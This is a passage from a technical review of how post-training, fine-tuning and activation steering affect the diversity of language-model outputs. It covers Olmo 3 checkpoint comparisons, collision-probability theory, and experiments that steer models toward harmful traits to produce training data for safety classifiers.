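The covariance rule also describes single training steps. Li, Im and Li (2026), in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, prove that entropy rises whenever likelier replies, on balance, lose probability. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives an extreme example of the opposite. The model's reward is the average log-probability of its own tokens, so likely replies get the highest reward and each update lowers entropy.

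The rule is more useful for explaining why entropy changes than for predicting how much it will change in a real training run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the covariance with measured changes in entropy and found mostly weak correlations. The paper suggests this is because the derivation assumes a simpler optimiser than the one used in practice.

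### Adding the same vector to every sample

Activation steering can make the activations of different samples more alike, as a toy calculation (not a published result) illustrates. Suppose two samples have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) at some layer, so their cosine similarity is 0. Steering adds λv to both, with v = (1, 1). At λ = 1 they become (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.8. At λ = 3 they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. As λ grows, the shared vector makes up more of each activation, and the cosine approaches 1.

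The replies may still differ. The difference between the two activations is (1, −1) at every λ, and a later layer that responds only to this difference could keep the samples distinct. Many models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which shrinks the difference from 1.41 to 0.28 at λ = 3 if the standard length is 1. But later layers are nonlinear and can magnify a small difference or erase it.

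Samples from one prompt also start with identical activations and differ only once the model has drawn different tokens, so at the first token only the vector's effect on the probabilities matters. If an operator adds the vector just before the model computes its token scores, with no rescaling in between, each token's score changes by λ times a fixed amount. This has the same form as guidance, with λ in place of α and the fixed amounts in place of s. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar result for concepts, whose log odds rise linearly with steering strength if activations are sums of nearly perpendicular concept directions.

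*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model of this kind. As strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and only the tokens most strongly tied to the target keep rising. Token C in the table rises and then falls because its s is 0, so it gains probability while mean s is negative and loses it once mean s is positive. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens within it, which leaves a range of strengths where the target is prominent but probability is not yet concentrated on a few tokens. The peak's position depends on the prompt, so no single λ is best for every request.

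The proofs assume that each concept is a separate set of words, that a prompt contains words from only one concept, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. None of these assumptions holds for a real model, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven language models. The theory also assumes that every sample receives the same vector. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* instead gives samples different vectors to make them differ more.

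### Why loosening a model admits failures

Setting α below 1 returns probability to the tokens that the instruction had suppressed. Suppose only token B in the table satisfies the instruction. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises the effective number of options from 3.0 to 3.5, but all the added variety comes from tokens that break the instruction, and the chance of a compliant token falls from 60% to 46%.

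Raising the temperature has a similar effect, which is worse when unsuitable tokens far outnumber suitable ones. Suppose ten suitable next tokens share 99% of the probability equally, and a thousand unsuitable ones share the other 1% equally. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 gives the unsuitable tokens about 18% in total. Each is still far less likely than any suitable token, but there are a hundred times as many. If the odds are the same at each of 20 tokens and one bad token spoils the reply, the share of good replies falls from 82% to 2%. Real models recover from some bad tokens, and many positions have only one plausible continuation, so the drop is usually smaller.

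Li and colleagues observed both directions in a single training process. They trained models as agents, which use tools over several steps, to do household tasks in a text game and buy products in a simulated online shop. Early on, entropy fell as the models learned to write valid commands, because probability moved from a wide range of malformed outputs to a smaller set of valid ones. Later, entropy repeatedly surged. The models represented right and wrong attempts so similarly that training against the wrong ones also made valid ones less likely. During these surges, the models repeated more sentences and more often chose product options that were not on the page, so a user would have found little of the added entropy useful.

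### When no trade-off follows

The derivations also identify cases in which compliance can rise without a loss of useful variety. One is steering that favours all compliant replies equally. Let c be the share of replies that comply. The total entropy is then

H = H(c) + c × H(compliant) + (1 − c) × H(non-compliant)

where H(c) is the entropy of the split itself, at most 0.69 nats. Suppose a model complies half the time, with eight equally likely good replies and a thousand equally likely bad ones. It has about 179 effective options. If steering removes the bad replies and leaves the odds among the good ones alone, only eight options remain, and raw diversity has collapsed. Yet diversity among compliant replies is exactly what it was. A reward of 1 for every compliant reply and 0 for the rest has this effect at its optimum when β is very small, although the experiment with 1 and 2 shows that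 training can miss that optimum.

Adherence and variety can rise together if an instruction favours replies that were unlikely without it. For example, a model might recommend the Grand Canyon 90% of the time and ten other places 1% of the time each. If the instruction "Suggest somewhere less famous" changes these shares to 10% and 9% each, the effective number of options rises from 1.7 to 11. At α = 2 it falls to about 10, because the Grand Canyon has almost disappeared and the other ten places are already equally likely, so no further gain is possible.

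An instruction may also leave some features of a reply open. A prompt for a picture of a dog does not specify the breed or the background, so images can differ in both and still match it. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* that strong guidance makes image models produce near-copies anyway. Their method adjusts the starting noise for a whole batch of images so that the results differ, and it penalizes straying too far from the original predictions. With guidance left on, this gave more varied batches across three image models, and the images still largely matched the prompt. Language models have no starting noise of this kind, so the method does not transfer to them directly.

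Target adherence and request compliance need not conflict either, provided the instruction leaves the content of the answer open. Sanchez and colleagues gave a chatbot instructions such as "write a sad response" and asked people to compare guided replies with ordinary ones. At α = 3, raters judged that the guided reply followed the instruction better in 75% of comparisons and was more relevant to the user's question in 52%, close to an even split. Relevance began to decline only at α = 4.

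Finally, developers can change what training aims for. GX-Chen and colleagues replace the reward of every reply above a quality threshold with

r(z) + β × log(p_ref(z) / p_ref(y))

where y is the reply and z is the good reply that the reference model finds most likely. When this goes into the formula for p*, the term p_ref(y) cancels, and every good reply gets the same probability. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with the new reward produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended questions, the better of two versions averaged 4.6 distinct replies per prompt, against 4.0 and 3.9 for two standard training methods, and also scored higher on a reward model that had played no part in training. Its embedding diversity was no higher than theirs, however, and remained below that of the model before training.

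## How post-training changes variety: comparisons of model checkpoints

Developers sometimes release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after a stage shows how the variety of the model's responses changed. The simplest comparison is between a base model and the aligned model made from it. Wang and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct to accompany their travel example. On open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations, the average number of distinct meanings among ten replies fell from 8.13 for the base model to 2.58 for the aligned model, while the average reward score rose from 1.28 to 7.62.

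Comparing two checkpoints cannot show whether the lost variety was useful or which training removed it. The count includes every reply, so some of the 8.13 meanings may come from replies that no user would accept. Llama's developers also trained the model in several ways between the two checkpoints, and any of these could have caused the narrowing.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

Olmo 3 is a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a checkpoint for every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 of its checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that range from summarising news to writing stories. They drew 16 replies per prompt and measured diversity mainly by mean embedding distance.

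The checkpoints lie on three routes that start from the same base model.

- The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their fine-tuning data were about 2.3 million worked answers from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse replies came next, and then reinforcement learning.
- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
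- The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. Their developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mix.

The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Route | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
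|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct models lost diversity at different stages but ended with similar amounts. Preference optimisation removed 23% of the base model's diversity on the Instruct route but only 4% on the Think route, probably because the Think models had little diversity left by then. Measured by the Vendi score, 16 replies from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct replies on average, and 16 replies from either final model were equivalent to about 1.8.

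The figure of −38 for Instruct fine-tuning can mislead, because that stage started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint rather than the base model. The Think checkpoint had only 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct fine-tuning raised this to 62%. So the first round of fine-tuning made the replies much more alike, and a second round on broader data made them more varied again.

Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little from the base model, which makes their 93% less impressive. On IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check, they complied with 49% of prompts on average, compared with 45% for the base model, 79% for the final Think model and 82% for the final Instruct model. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, RL-Zero models were right on the first attempt between 50% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

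Written reasoning might itself limit the variety of answers, so Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models skip it. They report that diversity did not recover on any task. This matches their scores for most tasks, but not for summaries. When the models summarized Reddit posts, embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse. The share that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%.

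Losing variety makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly and take the most common answer. On the grade-school problems, doing this with 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its mistakes differed from one another while its correct answers agreed. It raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, though that model was still far more accurate overall.

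### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

A model that stops making mistakes loses the variety of its mistakes, which no user will miss. The filter for correct replies that Karouzos and colleagues applied separates this harmless loss from the rest. With D_all for the embedding distance over all replies and D_correct for the distance over the correct ones, the share of the loss that remains among correct replies is

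share = (fall in D_correct) / (fall in D_all)

On IFEval, a reply is correct if it satisfies every constraint. Between the base model and the final Instruct model, D_all fell from 0.349 to 0.154 and D_correct fell from 0.333 to 0.155. The fall in D_correct (0.178) is 91% of the fall in D_all (0.195). The paper reports a share of 83.4% for the task as a whole but does not explain how it combines the checkpoints. The other shares it reports also differ from those calculated from its scores for the final models.

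| Task | Share reported | Share implied for the final models |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (explicit constraints) | 83.4% | 91% (Instruct), 95% (Think) |
| Mathematics, three sets | 57–64% | 60–71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% (Instruct), 65% (Think) |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | 10% (Instruct) |

The discrepancy matters most for MBPP, because it determines whether most of the lost variety was faulty code (if the share is 38%) or alternative working code (if it is above 60%). The HumanEval figure is also uncertain, because the paper gives the base model's pass rate as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

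For IFEval, every version of the calculation supports the same conclusion. The base model's failures added almost nothing to its diversity (0.349 versus 0.333), so a model could have stopped failing and kept nearly all its variety. Discarding bad replies therefore does not account for most of the drop, though the drop might still be a side effect of the training that taught the model to comply.

Results from one RL-Zero model suggest that training can improve compliance without reducing variety, at least up to a point. The model was rewarded for following instructions, and its compliance on IFEval prompts rose from 45% to 60%. The distance among its compliant replies was 0.371, higher than the base model's. But its compliance rose less than half as much as that of the final Think and Instruct models. On ordinary open-ended requests, its replies were 45% less diverse than the base model's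 and won only 33% of comparisons with them.

How researchers account for output quality can change which model looks more varied. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026), a study of where similar outputs come from, cites work in which preference-tuned models were more diverse than base and fine-tuned models when quality was taken into account.

### Stories and contested questions

No program can mark a story right or wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues could not make the same split for creative writing. They had GPT-4.1-mini compare each model's stories with the base model's. The final Think and Instruct models each won more than 97% of their comparisons, yet the Vendi score for 16 stories fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models kept all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons, so GPT-4.1-mini judged their stories no better than the base model's.

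The aligned models are clearly the better choice for someone who wants one story. A writer who asks 16 times for ideas also gets better prose from them, but with a much smaller set of plots and settings than the base model produces. Some of the base model's extra variety was surely incoherent text, but the study gives no estimate of how much.

Diversity also fell sharply on questions where people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested topics, both final models lost 78% of the base model's diversity. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Think lost 79% and Instruct 67%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's losses to its two teachers, whose answers cannot cover the range of views on such questions.

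The study used a classifier that detects whether one text supports or contradicts another, because embedding distance does not measure whether the remaining replies take different positions. A score above 1 means that replies to the same prompt contradict each other more than they agree. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's replies had grown similar in content but still sometimes contradicted each other, which could reflect either a range of opinions or inconsistency. None of the measures identifies which opinions disappeared.

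### Larger models lose more

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models, which have learned more, also keep more variety after post-training. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Every model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then gave each story one-word labels for eight attributes, such as location, genre and the main character's name. The diversity score is the average entropy of those labels.

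Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories, so the gap between the two versions grew with size. Letting the models brainstorm first, or asking for several different stories in one conversation, did not close the gap. Diversity generally still declined with size, although for Llama it stayed roughly level when the model wrote several stories in one conversation. Zhang and colleagues had already found this decline with ordinary prompts in *NoveltyBench*.

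*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found a similar ordering in the keywords of texts about climate change. Base models used the widest range of keywords, followed by small post-trained models and then larger post-trained models. The leading models in the study were somewhat more varied than large models of the previous generation, but no more varied than the small post-trained ones.

Springer and colleagues attribute the effect of model size to how closely a model fits its fine-tuning data. A large model can copy a narrow data set more exactly than a small one. In their training runs, models that better predicted held-out fine-tuning examples wrote less varied stories, as did models that had seen more examples.

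### Must fine-tuning narrow the output?

According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuning has no built-in direction. They compare a model with a target population, and ask how often two independent answers to the same question match. If the answers have probabilities p(a), this collision probability is

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target's. If people split 60–40 between two answers, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 90–10 agree 82% of the time, so R is about 1.6. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

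Write q for a fine-tuned model's probabilities, and b for the difference between their average over many training runs and the target p. The average error in collision probability then has three parts:

mean C(q) − C(p) = (variance of q between runs) + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

The variance and the squared error can only make a model's answers less varied. The final term can have either sign, and it is negative when the model puts too little probability on popular answers. For example, people might split 80–20 while a model that has barely started learning splits 50–50. Each b has a size of 0.3, the squared term is 0.18 and the last term is −0.36. With no variance between runs, the total is −0.18, and the model is too varied.

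Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

As a model gets closer to the target distribution, its diversity must therefore approach the target's. This guarantee is useful for short answers but soon becomes uninformative for longer ones, because divergence adds up over tokens. With a divergence of 0.01 per token, the model's and the target's probabilities can differ by at most 0.1 for a one-token answer. For a 100-token answer the limit is 1, which is the most any two probabilities can differ.

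They tested the prediction by fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on human answers to three large social surveys. The prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a multiple-choice question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started near 1, but on one survey a small amount of fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before it fell again. With more than roughly 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

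Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied in structure than accepted human solutions to programming problems, and the two Gemma models wrote programs that were less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four models towards the target ratio of 1, at which their programs would be as varied as the human ones.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. For example, a model that reverses a 60–40 split has exactly the right collision probability but the wrong majority. The survey result also concerns single choices from a list, so it is weaker evidence about stories or advice.

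Springer and colleagues found that more fine-tuning data reduced variety, while Skobelev and colleagues found that it brought variety to the human level. The results differ because more training brought each model closer to its training data, and the two kinds of data differed in variety. The survey answers came from thousands of people, whereas ordinary instruction data contain a much narrower range of replies than a base model can produce.

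Springer and colleagues confirmed this by changing the training data directly. They fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on equal-sized sets of about 200,000 short stories, each restricted to 5, 14 or 48 topics. Models trained on more varied sets wrote more varied stories. So fine-tuning on typical post-training data will usually make a model's output less varied, but fine-tuning in general doesn't have to.

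Training on human-written data does not reliably increase variety, however. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) trained models on teachers' writing and found only limited gains in the variety of teaching strategies. Fine-tuning on essay feedback was the exception, but the model then overused questions, which appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of the human comments it was trained on. Its vocabulary also became more repetitive.

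Preference optimisation favours replies with higher rewards rather than trying to reproduce a population of replies. This preference is a property of its optimum, according to the theory of KL-regularised training, and more preference data only locate that optimum more precisely. Skobelev and colleagues also cite evidence that human raters favour conventional replies even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward that captures those ratings perfectly will still favour conventional replies.

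### Keeping variety through training

If narrow data cause the problem, developers could collect broader data, as the second round of Olmo 3 fine-tuning suggests. Springer and colleagues propose annotation-anchored training as a way to keep using narrow data. The method separates the choice of what to write about, which a model should keep from pretraining, from the skill of writing a good reply, which it should learn afterwards.

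1. Before pretraining, another language model adds short tags to each passage of the training text, such as "location: Paris" or "topic: family relationships". The new model learns to predict the tags as well as the passages.
2. During fine-tuning, every example contains a prompt, tags for the reply, and the reply. The model practises predicting the reply but gets almost no training on the tags, so its habits in choosing tags stay close to those from pretraining.
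3. When a user sends a prompt, the model first draws some tags and then writes a reply to match them. The software hides the tags.

At 2.5 billion parameters, the base model scored 8.56 on the story measure, the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 6.88, and the annotation-anchored model scored 8.30. Annotation anchoring closed about 85% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the base model. It closed less of the gap at the other two sizes, 73% at 0.6 billion parameters and 56% at 1 billion.

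The models' ability was nearly the same with and without annotations. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 36.4% with and 35.4% without. At a given level of diversity, a judge model also rated the annotated models' stories higher. The judge's rating includes relevance to the prompt, but none of the tests checks explicit constraints, so they provide little evidence about request compliance.

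The tags must be present from the start of pretraining, which is the main obstacle to using the method. When Springer and colleagues added them only during fine-tuning, diversity stayed close to the ordinary level. Developers therefore cannot apply the method to a model they have already pretrained. Tagging the text also took about three days on a machine with eight processors, while pretraining the largest of the models took two. The same tags can be reused for models of any size, so tagging would take less time relative to pretraining for a large model.

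In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) start from an existing aligned model instead. They use BACo, which switches between a base and an aligned model mid-reply, to write three replies to each of 4,000 writing prompts. They then put markers around the text from the base model and fine-tune the aligned model on the marked replies. The fine-tuned model inserts the markers itself and writes more freely between them, so it no longer needs the base model.

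The table compares five aligned models before and after this training. A judge model rated relevance to the prompt from 1 to 5, and a reward model based on human preferences rated the writing from 1 to 10.

| Model | Vendi score | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 → 4.7 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7 → 4.2 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.4 → 3.4 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
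| Qwen3-8B | 3.3 → 3.9 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.5 → 3.3 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

With CreativeInstruct, diversity rose in all five models and the writing score rose in four, but relevance and coherence fell in all five. The paper describes quality as competitive, which is fair for the prose, but relevance is its closest measure of request compliance. By that measure, CreativeInstruct trades compliance for diversity, as the other methods do.

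Sahu and colleagues also asked people to compare groups of five stories generated with the Llama model on 50 prompts. Raters found the new model's stories more creative in 70.3% of comparisons and more diverse in 57.4%, but the majority for diversity was not statistically significant. The raters agreed so little about quality that the paper omits those judgments.

The evidence that the markers produce the variety is weaker. Training Llama on the same text without markers raised embedding distance from 0.31 to 0.44, and including the markers raised it only slightly more, to 0.46. The markers seem to matter more for quality. For Qwen2.5-7B, relevance was 2.76 without them and 3.84 with them.

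### What checkpoints can show about cause

A fall in diversity between two checkpoints shows that something in that training stage reduced it, but not which part was responsible, since the data, training method, length of training and style of the replies usually change together. Think and Instruct differ in their data, but also in whether the model writes out its reasoning and in which checkpoint fine-tuning started from. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the collapse in diversity, but their comparison supports only the weaker claim they make elsewhere in the paper, that the two vary together.

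The percentages for each stage are not fixed properties of the methods either. On the grade-school problems, preference optimisation on the Instruct route even raised diversity by 21% of the base level, and reinforcement learning then removed 37%. These percentages might have been quite different if the developers had run the stages in another order. Each checkpoint also comes from a single training run, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

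Comparisons across model sizes have a similar weakness. Each Qwen or Llama base model is a good match for its own instruction-tuned version, but developers may tune their large and small models differently, so a trend with size could partly reflect differences in tuning.

Experiments that change one thing and hold the rest fixed provide stronger evidence. The experiments with story sets of 5, 14 and 48 topics change how varied the data is, and the survey experiments change how much data there is. Both support the idea that fine-tuning moves a model towards the data it is fine-tuned on. But they used models with at most 4 billion parameters and only one stage of training, so they do not establish how much of the loss of variety in a finished assistant comes from fine-tuning and how much from preference optimisation.

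### From small open models to current ones

The most detailed checkpoint study used a model with 7 billion parameters. Companies that sell access to leading models rarely release the base versions, so outsiders usually cannot repeat the comparison on those models, though they can still measure how similar newer models' replies are.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each generate ten research hypotheses per scientific paper. Hypotheses from different models were nearly as similar as hypotheses from the same model. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), 16 replies from one model to a question with no uniquely correct answer amounted to 1.43 distinct formulations on average. Taking one reply from each of 16 models raised the average only to 1.69.

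Repeated sampling also produces far less variety than real people show. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) prompted GPT-5-mini with descriptions of survey respondents, running each description several times. The variance between runs was about 12% of the variance in real people's answers that the descriptions did not explain. The figure ranged from 4.5% for life satisfaction to 31.5% for loyalty towards leaders.

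However, newer models' answers still vary on some tasks, including analyses where a company may want one dependable result. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had models repeatedly find the main themes in the same 100 pieces of customer feedback. On a scale where 0 means identical themes every time, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.71. With 5,000 pieces of feedback, Claude Fable 5's score rose to 0.73.

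These results are all consistent with the Olmo 3 findings on open-ended questions, but without base versions they cannot show how much of the similarity post-training caused. The size trend gives some reason to expect larger models to lose more variety. Newer training recipes may counteract this loss, as suggested by the partial recovery among leading models in *Narrowing the Horizon*.

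## Experiments on variety when a model is steered towards a trait

Steering experiments can isolate a cause more easily than comparisons of checkpoints, because an operator can switch a steering vector on or off while keeping the model, prompts and sampling settings the same. Two such experiments from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In May, Deshpande and colleagues reported that stronger steering made replies more alike. In June, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* reported that steering usually made replies more varied.

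### Four traits at ten strengths

Safety classifiers need examples of bad replies, which aligned models rarely produce, so Deshpande and colleagues tried to generate them by steering. They used the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The four traits were toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination (false statements) and unfaithfulness (statements that a supplied text contradicts or does not contain). For each trait they took 128 examples that showed it and 128 that did not, paired them at random, and computed a steering vector in four ways. The first two were contrastive activation addition with and without scaling the vector to length 1. The third, logistic regression, fits a flat boundary between the two kinds of example and uses the direction perpendicular to it. The fourth, a recursive feature machine, trains a predictor several times, tracks which directions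 in activation space change its predictions most, and uses the main one.

They added the vectors at every layer at once and tested ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0. This gave 320 combinations of trait, model, method and strength. For each combination, the model wrote one reply to each of 100 prompts.

The prompts asked for ordinary, well-behaved answers. For unfaithfulness, the prompt told the model to support its answer with the supplied text, so a reply that adhered more to the target trait complied less with the request. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated adherence to the trait from 1 to 5, a score the paper calls success. A reward model rated coherence. Neither score measures compliance with the request.

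As λ rose, success generally rose and coherence fell. The main measure of variety across the set of replies was the compression ratio, inverted so that higher means more varied. Averaged over the four methods, this measure fell as λ rose in seven of the eight pairings of trait and model, with correlations down to −0.93. The exception was sycophancy on the 7B model, where the correlation was +0.73. Variety of vocabulary within a reply, measured by MTLD, also fell in seven of the eight pairings, but the correlations for toxicity and unfaithfulness were close to zero.

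Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering reduces variety across replies more than variety within them. The correlations can't establish this, because they are calculated from different kinds of data. Each MTLD correlation uses 1,000 individual replies. A compression ratio describes a whole set, so its correlation uses ten numbers, one per strength, and most of the noise between individual replies has cancelled out. Suppose λ explained 4% of the variance in MTLD between replies. The correlation would be −0.2 across the 1,000 replies, but about −0.9 across the ten averages. A correlation also measures how steadily something falls, not how far, so −0.93 is compatible with a small loss of variety.

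The exception is hard to explain. On the 7B model, two of the four sycophancy vectors made replies shorter as λ rose (correlations of −0.57 and −0.55). Short texts compress less well, so these replies would seem more varied. The researchers cut replies to the median length to limit this bias, but describe the correction as partial. Yet with plain contrastive activation addition, length was only weakly correlated with λ (−0.12), while variety was strongly correlated with it (+0.96).

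### What the set-level measure compares

Each set contains one reply to each of 100 prompts, so the compression ratio measures how much text repeats within each reply and across replies to different prompts. It does not measure how much replies to the same prompt vary.

Variety across different questions and variety across repeated answers to one question can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers one question with A or B and another with C or D, and steering makes it answer both with E, F or G. The number of different answers across the two questions falls from four to three, but a user who repeats one question can get three different answers instead of two.

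Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this at high strengths. They prove that as the strength grows without limit, a transformer's next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. The model rescales its activations to a standard size, so as the steering vector grows, the prompt's contribution shrinks towards zero and all prompts lead to the same distribution. That distribution can still contain many tokens, though sampling from it would produce nonsense. The strengths used in practice are far smaller, but the same effect could make answers to different questions more alike.

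Part of the fall in variety may be unrelated to the trait. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three small chat models along directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate features. When they steered equally hard in random directions as a control, the text still lost a third of its normal lexical diversity. The effect varied by model, and Llama-3.1-8B kept its usual diversity at the settings they examined. Standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, could show no failures at settings where lexical diversity had dropped to a third of normal.

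Deshpande and colleagues found that stronger steering reduced variety across prompts. They did not test a random vector for comparison, so their results do not show how much of the loss came from the trait and how much came simply from disturbing the model.

### Training classifiers on steered text

To find out whether the steered replies were useful, Deshpande and colleagues trained classifiers on them. They took existing training data for each trait, replaced the bad replies with steered ones, kept the good replies, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B to distinguish the two. They then tested it on real replies. For comparison, they trained one classifier on the original bad replies and another on bad replies obtained by prompting, using instructions they had refined over four to six rounds.

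The score is AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen bad reply as worse than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. All the steered replies came from the 7B model, which had combined success, coherence and varied vocabulary better than the 32B model. There were 112 runs, one for each combination of four traits, four methods and seven strengths from 0.4 to 1.0.

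| Trait | Original bad replies | Prompted | Best steered run | Steered runs that beat prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering beat prompting in 29 of the 112 runs, or 26%. In another 24 runs, the researchers steered towards unfaithfulness at a single layer, and by their count 12 of these beat prompting. That brings the total to 41 of 136, or 30%.

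The paper's claim that steering wins on three of the four traits is based on comparing the best of 28 steered runs with one prompted run, which favours steering. In practice, someone would have to choose a setting using validation data. If they pick the run with the highest validation AUROC, steering still wins clearly on sycophancy (0.771) and unfaithfulness (0.687), but on hallucination it falls just short of prompting (0.988).

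Replacing the original bad replies with steered ones also exaggerates how much the choice of setting would matter to a developer who has real examples. When the researchers added steered replies to the originals instead, even poor settings reached the same accuracy as the original data alone.

### A rule for choosing the strength

In these experiments, replies that showed the trait more strongly made worse training examples. Success correlated negatively with AUROC for all four traits.

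Hallucination with plain contrastive activation addition is the clearest case. As λ rose, success increased, while coherence and vocabulary variety decreased. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.94 at λ = 0.6 to 0.65 at λ = 0.7. At λ = 0.7, the steered replies presumably contained many false statements, but they no longer resembled the ones people need a classifier to catch.

Deshpande and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the setting with the highest harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity. They first rescale each component so that its lowest value in the sweep of strengths is 0 and its highest is 1. Suppose the weakest setting scores 0 for success and 1 for the other two, the strongest scores 1 for success and 0 for the other two, and a middle setting scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6. The harmonic mean is 0 at both ends and 0.63 in the middle. So when success rises steadily and the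 other two fall, a developer following the rule will never choose either end of the range, even if every strength in it is too high.

The table shows how each signal correlated with AUROC over the 28 runs for each trait. "Both" is the harmonic mean of success and coherence, and the last three columns add a diversity measure to it.

| Trait | Success | Coherence | Both | Both and MTLD | Both and compression ratio | Both and variety of four-word phrases |
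|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.77 | +0.81 | +0.29 | +0.36 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Sycophancy | −0.41 | −0.69 | +0.38 | +0.35 | +0.38 | +0.43 |
| Unfaithfulness | −0.57 | +0.60 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.27 |
| Toxicity | −0.79 | +0.88 | +0.08 | +0.18 | +0.49 | +0.43 |

The three-part rule's main advantage is that its correlation with usefulness was never negative. Coherence alone predicted usefulness much better for three of the traits, but for sycophancy it would have led a developer to the worst settings. The rule's predictions were still weak. Its strongest correlation, 0.49, accounts for about a quarter of the variance in AUROC, and its weakest, 0.10, for 1%.

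Including diversity helped most for toxicity, where no steered run beat prompting. It changed little for sycophancy and hallucination. The 28 runs for each trait pool four extraction methods, so the correlations reflect both steering strength and differences between methods.

The rule did better in the 24 single-layer runs, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65 depending on the diversity measure, but those runs cover only one trait and one method. The best single-layer run reached an AUROC of 0.692, close to the 0.697 from steering every layer, which was more dependable. The paper reports that steering every layer succeeded in 12 of 28 comparable runs, but in its results table, all seven runs with this trait and method beat prompting.

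A developer could reasonably use the rule to discard bad settings before starting training runs, but it is too weak to pick the best remaining setting.

### Steering that raised diversity

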